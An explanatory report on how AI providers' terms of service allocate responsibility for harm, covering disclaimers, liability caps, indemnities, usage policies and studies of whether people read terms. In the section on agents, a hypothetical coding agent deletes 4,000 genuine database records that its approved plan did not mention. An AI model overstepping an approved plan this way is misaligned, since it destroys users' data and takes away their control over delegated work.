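# Standard-form terms of service and the allocation of responsibility for AI safety

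## What are AI terms of service, and what kinds of responsibility do they assign?

Terms of service are the contract between a company that runs an online service and the people who use it. An AI provider, a company that offers an AI model or service (such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude), writes its own terms, and users accept them when they sign up or start typing. Lawyers call these standard-form terms, or boilerplate, meaning that one side drafts them and offers them to everyone on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found online terms for all 86 generative AI tools in its sample, although the sample had already dropped two products that had no public customer terms.

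Much of an AI provider's terms of service deals with ordinary matters such as prices and refunds. But providers also use the terms to ban dangerous uses and to settle who pays when the AI causes harm. This divides responsibility for AI safety between providers and their users, few of whom read the terms and almost none of whom can negotiate them. Legislators and courts are still working out many of the same questions, and Newman and Sawicki warn that providers may settle them first through their terms. Whether such terms can divide responsibility fairly depends on what they contain and on what "responsibility" means.

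### The documents a user accepts

Individuals who subscribe to a chatbot accept consumer terms, while firms that buy access for their staff or build the model into their own products accept commercial terms. Which terms apply depends more on the type of account than on the tool. According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, which lists the company's legal documents, the consumer terms cover its coding agent, Claude Code, on a personal plan. The commercial terms cover it when a programmer uses it through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. Terms can also depend on location. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and a different text applies to everyone else.

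A usage policy lists the uses that a provider forbids. Providers often incorporate it into their terms by reference, so a person who accepts the terms also accepts this separate document. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the company's usage policy this way. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to follow its usage policies and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies" that the company makes available. Several documents can apply to a single feature. Someone who publishes a website with ChatGPT accepts OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) as well as the general terms, the usage policies, the service terms (rules for particular features) and the relevant documentation.

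Studies differ on which documents count as part of a provider's terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) treats all the documents that govern a provider's AI feature as one "composite accountability framework". In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) included a linked document only if the provider clearly made it part of the terms, and still had 21 documents for six consumer chatbots.

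Some important documents fall outside the contract. OpenAI tells users that its privacy policy is worth reading but "does not form part of these Terms". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions system cards in its consumer terms. These technical reports describe a model's safety tests and known weaknesses, and they are often the most informative safety documents a provider publishes. Both companies also include an entire-agreement clause, which limits the contract to the terms and whatever they incorporate. If a developer reports in a system card that a model rarely makes medical errors, that statement is therefore probably not a contractual promise, though consumer law may still give some weight to a company's public statements.

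### The main types of clause

Seven types of clause matter most for safety. The examples below come from an invented chatbot company called Heron.

| Clause | What it does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rule | Forbids or requires certain behaviour by the user | "You may not use Heron to write malware." |
| Warranty disclaimer | States that the provider makes no promise about quality, accuracy or fitness for a purpose | "Heron offers its answers as is and does not promise that they are correct." |
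| Liability cap | Limits the damages the provider must pay, often to a small sum or to recent fees | "Heron will pay you no more than $100, whatever your loss." |
| Indemnity | Commits one party to cover the other's losses from claims by third parties | "If someone sues Heron over your use of it, you will pay Heron's costs." |
| Age rule | Sets a minimum age, sometimes with a parent's permission | "You must be at least 16." |
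| Arbitration clause | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | "An arbitrator, not a judge or jury, will decide any dispute." |
| Unilateral modification clause | Lets the provider change the contract without the user's agreement | "Heron may change these terms. If you keep using Heron, you accept the new version." |

Terms vary between companies. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until 18, and sends most disputes to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18 and sends disputes to the courts of San Francisco. Anthropic requires an indemnity from every consumer, while OpenAI's consumer terms require one only from businesses and organisations. Some terms also indemnify the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company covers its API customers against claims that the model's output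 infringes someone's intellectual property, with listed exceptions.

Three kinds of clause reduce what the provider may have to pay. A warranty disclaimer removes one ground for a claim, since a user can hardly complain that the provider broke a promise it never made. A liability cap limits what the user can recover on other grounds, such as negligence. An indemnity lets the provider recover from the user what it has to pay to people outside the contract. A unilateral modification clause lets the provider change any of these clauses later.

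### Preventing harm and paying for it

OpenAI tells its users, "You are responsible for Content", which includes both what they type and what the model replies. This could mean a duty to prevent harm beforehand, by checking an answer, supervising an agent or refraining from some use altogether, or a duty to bear the loss afterwards. Legal scholars draw a similar line between conduct-regulating rules and loss-allocation rules, for which Newman and Sawicki cite William Landes and Richard Posner's 1987 book on the economics of tort law. Conduct rules and age rules mainly concern prevention, while disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities concern losses.

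The two duties are connected because a person who expects to pay for an accident has an incentive to prevent it. But a contract can shift the loss to someone who lacks the means to prevent the accident, and then the incentive is of no use.

Suppose Heron licenses its model to Carewell, a firm that makes a health app. Ana, who uses the app, asks it how much of a children's painkiller to give her four-year-old son, Leo. The medicine comes in two strengths, the model confuses them, and Leo ends up in hospital.

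Four parties recur in this report's examples. Heron is the provider. Carewell is the business customer, which uses the provider's model in its own work or builds it into a product for others, as OpenAI's commercial agreement allows. Ana is the end user, who uses the service directly or through a business customer's product. The system has harmed Leo, an outsider who never accepted its terms. A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, so a liability cap that Ana accepted does not by itself limit what Leo can claim.

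Suppose that Ana's terms contain the usual language: she must check every answer before relying on it, she uses the app at her own risk, and nobody owes her more than $100. If a court enforces all of that, the family's own losses, such as the wages Ana gives up to stay with her son, fall on Ana. Yet the terms do not make her any better able to prevent a wrong answer. She cannot inspect the model's training data, run a thousand dose questions through it to see how often it fails, or see the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of each user's message). She asked because she did not know the dose, so she may not recognize a wrong one. Pandit and colleagues make the same complaint about the six real chatbots they studied, whose users can only "change inputs and hope for the best".

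Ana could easily have checked the answer by reading the label or calling a pharmacist, and users are well placed to catch some errors. But this is mostly an argument for good warnings. A warning next to the answer to compare the strength on the bottle would help her prevent the mistake just when she needs to, while the same warning deep in the terms helps only if she has read it and remembers it.

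Conduct rules can work better when they apply to someone able to follow them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation about a medicine or its dose before it goes out as advice to someone who might rely on it, and the reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy. A firm like Carewell can comply by hiring a pharmacist. Users can also follow some rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their behalf. OpenAI makes users responsible for what their agents do and asks them to set limits and review the agents' actions. This is demanding, but users do decide what an agent may access.

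The fit is worse when the rule applies to the person asking for help. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policies to bar "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. OpenAI told the broadcaster that this was not a new change. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) noted that the chatbot still produced legal advice, including draft contracts, for anyone who asked. OpenAI could have trained the model to decline such requests, but instead it wrote a rule for users and kept control over what the model would answer.

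### Why providers use standard forms

The strongest practical argument for standard forms is that individual negotiation would be expensive. Pandit and colleagues cite a projection of more than 700 million ChatGPT users. Negotiating with each for ten minutes would take about 117 million hours, a full year's work for some 58,000 lawyers, and users would end up paying for it.

Uniform terms also help with safety, because a ban on designing weapons would do little if customers could negotiate exemptions. Providers do make exceptions, though, and Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. A provider can also rewrite its terms much faster than a legislature can pass a law. By November 2026, for example, OpenAI had rules for agents that spend their users' money. Providers can act this quickly because they can change their terms unilaterally, which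 also leaves users unsure what they have agreed to.

In the United States, debate over such contracts usually starts from "Contracts of Adhesion", a 1943 essay by the law professor Friedrich Kessler. Kessler accepted that mass production needs mass contracts, and that society can gain from the lower costs. But he worried that when a firm dominates its market, or all its competitors use the same clauses, customers can only take the terms or go without, and the firm is in effect making law for people who have no say in it.

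Karl Llewellyn, the chief architect of the US Uniform Commercial Code, proposed a way to handle this problem in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He argued that a customer specifically agrees only to the few points the parties discussed, such as the product and the price. The customer gives "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, as long as its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the main bargain. On this view, it hardly matters that Ana never read Carewell's terms, as long as a $100 cap is reasonable in a contract for health information. Llewellyn's formula leaves open how to decide whether it is.

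### Four tests of a fair allocation

One way to judge whether an allocation is fair is to ask whether the party who carries the responsibility agreed to it knowingly, can control the risk, and can bear the loss, and whether the arrangement protects outsiders.

For Ana's click to count as knowing agreement, she would have to know that the clause exists and have some idea of what it would mean for her if the app got a dose wrong.

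The question about control draws on the work of Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. Suppose, for illustration, that one dose question in 100,000 leads to an injury, at an average cost of $50,000 per injury. The expected loss is 50 cents per question. Heron could check each answer against a drug database for 2 cents. Ana could phone a pharmacist, which would take ten minutes of her time, worth perhaps $3. Assume that either step would prevent the injury.

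If Heron has to pay for injuries, it will spend 2 cents on the check to save 50, and the injuries will stop. If users have to pay, the injuries will continue even though a 2-cent remedy exists, because on the arithmetic alone even a user who has read every clause and knows the odds will not spend $3 to avoid a 50-cent risk. An enforceable $100 cap has almost the same effect as shifting the whole loss to users, because it cuts Heron's expected bill to a tenth of a cent per question, far less than the check costs. Heron might still install the check to protect its reputation or satisfy a regulator, but no longer to avoid paying damages. The answer can change with other numbers, so if a glance at the label catches most of the errors and the database misses them, Ana is the least-cost avoider.

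The ability to bear a loss is a separate factor. Heron can buy insurance or spread the cost of injuries across all its customers through its prices. A family that already has a $50,000 bill can do neither. But a three-person start-up may be no better able to pay than the family, so this factor does not always count against the provider.

Outsiders such as Leo were never asked to agree to the terms, so we need to ask separately whether they can recover their losses from someone who is able to pay. As long as Leo can, Heron and Carewell may divide his losses between themselves however they like.

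The four answers will sometimes differ. A person who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud has full control over his own conduct but may have no money to compensate the victims. A hospital with good lawyers may knowingly take on a risk that it can do little to reduce, perhaps in return for a lower price. Its signature is a decent reason to hold it to that bargain, but that reason does not extend to its patients, who did not sign the contract.

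## What do today's AI terms say about who answers for harm?

Ana's contract with Carewell is fictional, but its clauses are ordinary. Most AI providers promise nothing about the quality of their models' answers, limit what they will pay if an answer does damage, and make users responsible for whatever the model produces. Four studies from 2026 support this, although they covered different companies and different questions.

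### The clauses in 86 AI tools

Newman and Sawicki, both law professors, ran the largest of the four studies. In late 2024 they merged the venture capital firm a16z's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a list of the AI products that clients of a technology law firm most wanted to track, which gave them 101 products. One soon shut down, and they dropped 14 others, mostly because the provider sold cloud infrastructure or relied heavily on private contracts. The remaining 86 range from ChatGPT to a photo-retouching site called Cleanup Pictures. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them coded each set, and Newman and Sawicki resolved disagreements between coders.

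| Clause | Tools (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Lets one side change the terms without the other's consent | 83 | 96.5% |
| Rules out whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Requires the user to indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Tries to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Caps or fixes damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Cancels earlier promises and statements | 58 | 67.4% |
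| Sends disputes to arbitration | 47 | 54.7% |
| Bars class actions | 44 | 51.2% |
| Requires the provider to indemnify the user if output infringes copyright | 2 | 2.3% |

These figures come from the study's tables; its text and footnotes sometimes give slightly different ones. They are percentages of tools, not users, so ChatGPT and Cleanup Pictures count equally. This matters most for indemnities, because OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for them. The share of users who have promised to indemnify their provider is therefore probably well below 87%.

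Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is a common ground for injury claims. The negligence figure needs the most careful reading because Newman and Sawicki counted quite different wordings as attempts to void such claims. The terms of Adobe Firefly, an image generator, disclaim "all liability for any actions" that result from using it. Anthropic's terms count because they say people use Claude "solely at your own risk", which doesn't mention negligence. The wording cited from SeaArt, another image site, is narrower still, since it makes users assume the risk of content made by other users. The 73 tools all have some language of this kind, but whether it would defeat an injured person's claim is a separate legal question.

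The most common cap on damages, used by 41 tools, is a mixed formula, such as Adobe Firefly's limit of $100 or the last three months' payments, whichever is greater. Another 24 tools limit damages to what the user has paid, which is nothing for a free account. Only seven set a fixed sum, ranging from $50 to $500. These counts are approximate, because the study's example of a fixed sum, from the text-to-speech app Speechify, is actually a limit based on the user's payments. The amounts are small under all three types of cap, and Newman and Sawicki expect that a typical user who won a case would collect no more than about $100.

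Many users might not get that far, because nearly all the terms also exclude categories of damages. These usually include consequential damages, roughly the losses that follow from a product's failure, as opposed to the value of the product itself. With a chatbot, those are almost all the losses that matter. For example, if a chatbot gives Ana a wrong answer about a medicine, she loses a few cents of her subscription and perhaps weeks of wages.

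Indemnities instead require users to reimburse the provider. In 60 of the 75 tools that require one, it applies whenever a person's use of the service leads to a third-party claim. Suppose Carewell's terms contain such a clause, and Leo, through a guardian, wins damages from Carewell for his overdose. Carewell could then ask his mother to reimburse it. A court might well refuse to enforce the clause, but as written it would make an injured child's family pay for his compensation. Providers rarely indemnify users in return. Only Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot promised to cover their users, in some circumstances, against claims that the output infringed copyright.

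Newman and Sawicki also describe a user bound by every type of clause found in more than half of the tools' terms. That user would lose access to the courts, any negligence claim and any claim based on earlier promises, and would face a cap on damages. This composite is a little unfair, since common clauses need not all appear in the same contract. Their counts of actual combinations are better evidence. The terms of 50 of the 86 tools (58%) exclude warranties, cancel earlier promises and purport to void negligence claims.

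AI providers compare well with other online companies on one point, since their terms less often require arbitration or bar class actions. Newman and Sawicki cite a 2025 study by the law professor Andrea Boyack, who surveyed 100 companies outside generative AI and found arbitration clauses in 66% of the terms and class-action waivers in 65%. The figures for the AI tools were 54.7% and 51.2%. Most of the AI arbitration clauses also have exceptions, and 31 of the 47 allow cases in small-claims court. Part of the gap may come from foreign providers, because 19 of the tools send disputes outside the United States, and compulsory arbitration for consumers is mainly an American practice.

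Some of the drafting is careless. The terms of Janitor AI, a site for chatting with AI characters, seem to send disputes to the courts of a nonexistent "Netherlands County" in California.

### Responsibility for the model's answers

Pandit and colleagues studied only six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) but read their terms much more closely. They assessed copies of the terms from 6 November 2025 from the position of a consumer in the EU. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, one per service, and each annotator separately answered 59 questions. These included whether the terms gave any measure of quality, who was liable for inputs and outputs, and what happened to users who broke the rules.

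Paired readers disagreed 86 times in total, on roughly a quarter of the answers, usually because one had recorded something the other had not. An annotator with experience of legal terms then went through each disagreement with the pair until they reached a consensus. This method is sensible, but the disagreements are themselves informative, because the readers differed on what the contracts contained even though they were looking for answers to a list of questions.

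All six providers made users solely responsible for ensuring that inputs and outputs complied with the provider's rules, and liable if a third party complained. None accepted liability for inputs or outputs, and none explained how users could ensure that outputs complied. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but no provider explained which violations would lead to a suspension and which would end the contract.

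The entries for Google are less reliable than the rest. One table lists a warranty disclaimer for Gemini, but according to the text, every provider except Google offered its service "as is" without assurances. Both could be true if Google disclaims warranties with different wording. In the text, Google is also not among the providers that ban reverse engineering, but the summary table marks reverse engineering as forbidden for all six. On training, one table has "not applicable" for Google where another has "yes". The web version of the tables, which Pandit and colleagues published with the paper, has the same conflicts. The conflicts don't affect the main finding, because Google's users answer for inputs and outputs in both the tables and the text.

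OpenAI's consumer terms of January 2026, which *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* quotes, require that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms, which took effect in October 2025, warn that answers may contain serious errors even when they look accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity", according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. xAI's terms of April 2026 similarly include use at the user's sole risk, user responsibility, service provided "as is" and a liability cap among their main elements, according to Loyal Agents, a project that keeps dated copies of providers' terms.

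Anthropic's warning is accurate and useful, but it is also a good reason to doubt that checking will work. A reader who follows it knows that a precise, confident answer may be wrong, but she needs another source or some knowledge of the subject to tell which answers to distrust.

A clause in Mistral's terms affects safety more directly. According to Pandit and colleagues, it bars the French company's customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires them to. The EU's AI Act uses this term for malfunctions that lead to outcomes such as death or serious damage to someone's health, and it makes companies responsible for reporting them. Mistral may have written the clause for business customers, perhaps to avoid duplicate or mistaken reports. But its terms did not exempt individual consumers, and a person who sees an AI system cause serious harm should be free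 to tell a regulator.

The terms also differ in how they handle changes. Of the 83 tools in Newman and Sawicki's sample with a modification clause, 47 allow changes without meaningful notice, and some providers merely update the date at the top of the page. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services gave EU consumers 30 days' notice of new terms. This notice offers limited protection, because all six providers could still change the service itself without warning. A provider could replace the model behind a chatbot, and a user who had learned where the old model made mistakes would have to learn where the new one does.

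AI providers were already using terms like these in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Pandit and colleagues cite research on 13 providers whose terms at that time left users with the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. Those researchers argued that AI companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like the web hosts and social networks that US and EU law shields from much of the liability for what their users post.

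The comparison with web hosts is weak on the most important point, which is who wrote the text. A web host stores text that somebody else wrote, but when Ana asks about a dose, Heron's model writes the answer. Laws that protect hosts rest partly on the idea that a company should not have to answer for other people's words, and it is hard to see why that idea should cover a company whose own product wrote the words.

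### What the provider forbids

The rules of conduct vary much more than the liability clauses. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They started with Anthropic's terms, because these were the most comprehensive, then checked the other four against them and added any new rules. They sorted the rules into 15 categories, such as child safety, fraud and misinformation. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven.

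These scores measure how much guidance a user gets, and a detailed list is more helpful to someone who wants to follow the rules. The scores partly reflect the method, since the categories came from the headings that Anthropic and OpenAI use. A gap doesn't mean that a provider permits something, because all five ban illegal activity, which rules out most of what the longer lists spell out.

Each prohibition added to a usage policy can also give users another way to become liable for the provider's losses. The policy is often part of the terms, and breaking the terms triggers the user indemnity in 64 of the 75 tools where Newman and Sawicki found one. A researcher who studies emotions in social media posts, for example, could breach Anthropic's ban on inferring people's emotions without meaning any harm. Davidson and colleagues found several such problems for legitimate research, and they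 propose a standard addendum that would permit such research under ethical oversight.

Providers sometimes promote uses that their terms discourage. OpenAI states in its service terms that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues describe the terms and the product as somewhat at odds. OpenAI could reply that people can ask about their health without seeking a diagnosis. But OpenAI knows what its users ask, and someone with a rash is unlikely to stop short of asking for a diagnosis.

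They make a similar point about Anthropic, which classes healthcare as a high-risk use and launched Claude for Healthcare in the same month. That case is weaker because Anthropic requires review by a qualified person, which a hospital can arrange.

### Can users control what a model produces?

Pandit and colleagues' main objection is that users answer for something they cannot control. Users also cannot see how the provider's automatic filters decide what breaks the rules. The natural reply is that a chatbot produces nothing until someone types a request, and that the user then decides what to do with the result. Which side is right depends on the kind of harm.

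The reply is good for cases of deliberate misuse. In late December 2025, people began using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs without their consent. Davidson and colleagues report at least 20,000 such images by early January. Those users chose the request and the victim, so they deserve the blame.

But Pandit and colleagues recount that X, the social network that hosts Grok, maintained that only users were responsible for the chatbot's output. This does not follow. xAI could have blocked such requests for everyone, which no user could do. xAI and the users both had control over the harm, so both could reasonably answer for it. xAI's terms did little to help. Davidson and colleagues found that they included rules on child safety, but none that specifically banned fake intimate images of adults.

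Responsibility is harder to assign when a user asks an honest question. Like Ana, she controls whether she acts on the answer but not whether it is right, and a duty to check helps only if she knows how to check. OpenAI's wording partly allows for this by tying the duty to the user's "use case", but she must still judge how much checking that use case needs.

Users have the least control over faults they cannot see. Newman and Sawicki found 36 tools whose terms make users guarantee that their use will not infringe anyone's intellectual property. Someone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse cannot tell whether the result copies a painting she has never seen. US law allows damages of up to $30,000 per work even for innocent infringement. If a provider lost $300,000 over ten such pictures, it could seek that sum from the user under the indemnity, while the terms might cap her own claims against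 the provider at $100.

Newman and Sawicki accept that most providers have commercial reasons not to sue their customers. But they point out that the American record industry sued individual file-sharers in the 2000s, and that a trustee winding up a bankrupt AI company may have a duty to collect whatever its former users owe.

An older rule in US copyright law makes a shop directly liable for books its staff photocopy, but not for books customers copy on its machines. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two cases, because neither the user nor the provider chooses the exact output. Newman and Sawicki would let courts decide, case by case, who had more influence over a particular result. A broad indemnity makes that decision pointless, since the user has to pay even when the court finds the provider responsible.

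### When an agent acts

Agents make the question of control harder, because the user may learn of a mistake only after the agent has made it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* compares 14 documents that govern nine AI coding tools, in the versions available in February 2026. Two researchers coded the clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegated use. They found that the terms treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, so delegating a task counts as doing it oneself.

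The evidence is thinner for some tools than for others. For Amazon's CodeWhisperer, the only document was a 2023 service level agreement, a type of contract that normally deals with uptime. The fuller sets of terms show a clear enough pattern of placing responsibility on users. GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Replit, which runs an online coding platform, requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use.

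Anthropic's consumer terms explicitly cover agents. They define "Actions" to include operating software and interacting with other systems, and they make the user responsible for "all Actions" as well as all inputs. Another clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, warns that actions may not "operate as you intended". Together, the two clauses make users answer for what Claude does on their behalf, even if they did not intend it.

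Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. The agent proposes a plan, the programmer approves it, and the agent then deletes 4,000 genuine records that the plan did not mention. The programmer was at fault both for giving the agent access to the live database and for not making a backup first. But the deletion departed from the approved plan, and the provider is in a much better position than the programmer to make agents keep to their plans.

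*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* proposes assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving a plan, carrying it out and putting the result into use. In the example, the programmer would answer for the access and the missing backup, and the provider might answer for the departure from the plan. This would require a reliable record of the prompts, the agent's steps and the version of the model. Without one, the programmer could hardly prove what the agreed plan was.

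Loyal Agents notes that companies that build agents on someone else's model can accept limited duties towards their own customers even when the model provider accepts none. For example, a travel company whose booking agent runs on Heron's model could promise to refund any flight that the customer did not approve. The company would then have a reason to make the agent ask for approval before it pays.

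## How many people read the terms, and what do readers understand?

Hardly anyone reads online terms before accepting them. In the best field data, only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and half of those who did closed it within 30 seconds. The documents are long and written in difficult language. Yet people often believe that a contract binds them even if they have never read it, so unread terms can still affect their behaviour.

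Most of this evidence is older than ChatGPT. Newman and Sawicki write that very few people read the terms of generative AI tools, but the study they cite tracked software shoppers in 2007. The comparison is reasonable, since AI terms resemble software licences and people accept them in much the same way. If anything, someone opening a free chatbot account probably has less reason to read the terms than someone about to pay for a program.

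### What software shoppers did

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) analysed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. An earlier version (2009) gives detailed counts for 45,091 households and 66 companies. The households belonged to a panel whose members let a research company record every web page they visited and how long they stayed on it. The researchers listed the addresses of all the licence agreements on the companies' websites, then looked for visits to those pages in January 2007. They counted anyone who kept a licence open for at least one second as having accessed it, which is a generous definition of a reader.

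Many people visit a software company's website with no intention of buying anything, perhaps to find a manual. Bakos and colleagues therefore used three definitions of a shopper, each stricter than the last. These are the results for companies that charged for their software:

| Visits that count as shopping | Number of visits | Visits that opened the licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed at least two pages | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
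| Viewed at least five pages | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Started to check out | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |

The highest readership rate under any definition was 0.17%, or six licence readers among 3,534 visits that reached a checkout. This rate counts all of a person's visits to one company during the month as a single visit.

Even the people who opened the licence page did not read much. Their median time on the page was 29 seconds, and the average licence had 2,277 words. Someone reading 250 to 300 words a minute would get through 120 to 145 words in that time, roughly a twentieth of the document.

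Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the software was free, which suggests that the few who look do so because something seems suspicious. If AI users behave the same way, OpenAI's and Google's terms will get less scrutiny than an unknown start-up's, even though they affect far more people.

A shopper could also learn about a licence from someone else, so Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular websites that might discuss licence terms, including consumer-advice and technology news sites. In 148,552 shopping sessions, only three people reached anything about licence terms, and one of those was a mock licence.

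The study left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" before paying, which matters because AI providers often ask for such a click. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) compared retailers that required the click with those that didn't, using data on 47,399 households and 81 software retailers. Requiring the click raised readership by about 0.36%. If this means percentage points, as it seems to, the click added about one extra reader for every 280 shoppers.

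People also spend little time on terms that appear on the screen automatically. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* reports that about 2,500 people installing a real program spent a median of six seconds on the licence screen. On the generous assumption that a very fast reader could finish the agreement in two minutes, MeasuringU estimated that no more than 8% of users read it in full.

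### The NameDrop experiments

Browsing records can show that someone opened a licence, but not what they noticed. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested what people notice by asking students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network with outrageous clauses in its terms. They later ran a similar experiment on Americans aged 50 and over (*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, 2022). Participants could skip the privacy policy with a click, but the terms of service appeared on everyone's screen.

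| | Students | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the terms | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Median time on the terms | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Estimated time needed to read them | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |

The students' version required users to give NameDrop their first-born child. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), the clause stayed enforceable until 2050 for anyone who had no children yet. Another clause let NameDrop share data with the US National Security Agency and others, and warned that this could affect users' chances of getting a job or a bank loan. The version for older adults required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Users who could not spare a kidney could offer a substitute, such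 as a hand or an eyeball.

The famous finding that 98% of the students missed the clauses is less solid than the reading times. In the kidney experiment, the researchers asked participants to describe any concerns about the policies, and only four of the 500 mentioned the clause. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch conclude that the other 496 probably did not notice it. But 83 people rejected the terms, and some may have seen the clause and refused without explaining why. Other participants may have noticed it and taken it for a joke. Still, the median participant spent about half a minute on a document of 4,741 words, so most can't have read more than a fraction of it.

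Rejecting the terms was also an unreliable sign of reading them. Students who declined spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted, but the difference was not significant among the older adults.

About a quarter of the participants in these experiments opened the privacy policy, more than a hundred times the rate at which software shoppers opened licences. Much of this gap probably comes from the set-up. The older adults knew they were taking part in a survey and chose between two buttons, one for signing up and one for reading the policy. Software shoppers had to find a link while trying to buy something.

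Browsing data show how often people look for the terms when they are busy with something else, and a laboratory sign-up shows how much attention they pay to terms already in front of them. The NameDrop sign-up may understate that attention, because its users had little to lose and the researchers told them they could delete their accounts afterwards. But in a laboratory sign-up, researchers can insert a clause and see who objects, which they cannot do with browsing records. Neither method shows what Ana would remember about Carewell's terms when she asks about a dose months after signing up.

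Asking people whether they read the terms isn't a very reliable measure. The older adults said they spent an average of 12 to 13 minutes on the terms of sites such as Facebook when they joined, about nine times as long as they spent on NameDrop's.

### What it would cost to read everything

People who skip the terms are not necessarily careless, because reading them all would take an enormous amount of time. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how much. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited about 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its own inputs produce 244.)

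McDonald and Cranor also estimated the monetary value of the time it takes to read privacy policies. They valued an hour at work at twice the average wage, or $35.86, and an hour at home at a quarter of the wage, or $4.48. The total came to $3,534 per person and $781 billion for the whole country. Most of this total comes from the high value they placed on working time. If every hour had the lower value, the national total would be about $240 billion.

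Reading time also understates the effort of understanding a document. McDonald and Cranor gave 212 people a privacy policy and asked five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could add them to a marketing list. The median participant needed 23 or 24 minutes to answer the questions for policies of about 2,500 words, which take ten minutes to read from start to finish.

An AI user may have to read several documents for a single service. Suppose that Heron's consumer terms run to 5,000 words, its usage policy to 3,000 and its rules for particular features to 4,000. These lengths are invented, but the first is close to NameDrop's terms, which the researchers adapted from LinkedIn's. The total is 12,000 words:

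- At 250 words a minute, reading them takes 48 minutes.
- The meta-analysis that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite gives a normal range of 175 to 300 words a minute for adults reading non-fiction, so most people would need between 40 and 69 minutes.
- A privacy policy as long as NameDrop's would add 7,727 words, bringing the total to 79 minutes at 250 words a minute.

Ten minutes of Ana's time cost $3 in the earlier example, so the 48 minutes cost her $14.40. The expected loss from a wrong answer in that example was 50 cents per question, so she would need to ask 29 questions about doses before the expected losses matched the cost of reading. Reading the terms could prevent those losses only if she learned something that changed what she did, and she would have to start again whenever Heron revised its documents. On these numbers, skipping the terms is sensible, and it would be odd to treat it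 as a sign that she is happy with them.

### Hard to understand, even for people who try

Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, tested the sign-up contracts of 500 popular US websites. Their title refers to a rule of US contract law that generally holds people to terms whether or not they have read them. One of their two tests was the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − (1.015 × average words per sentence) − (84.6 × average syllables per word)

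A higher score means easier text, and researchers and government agencies commonly treat 60 as the minimum for consumers. The other test, Flesch-Kincaid, uses the same two inputs to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The usual recommendation for consumer documents is an eighth-grade level, which American pupils reach at about 13.

A study of 500 website sign-up contracts found that the average one was about as hard to read as an academic journal article. Understanding it required more than 14 years of education, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *University study finds online consumer contracts too complex*. The ABA Journal's *99% of website sign-up contracts are unreadable, study finds* reports that 498 of the 500 missed the recommended readability score. *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts* found similar results for the largest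 US retailers, banks, and digital and software companies, whose contracts were written at a college reading level, at least six grades above that of the average adult.

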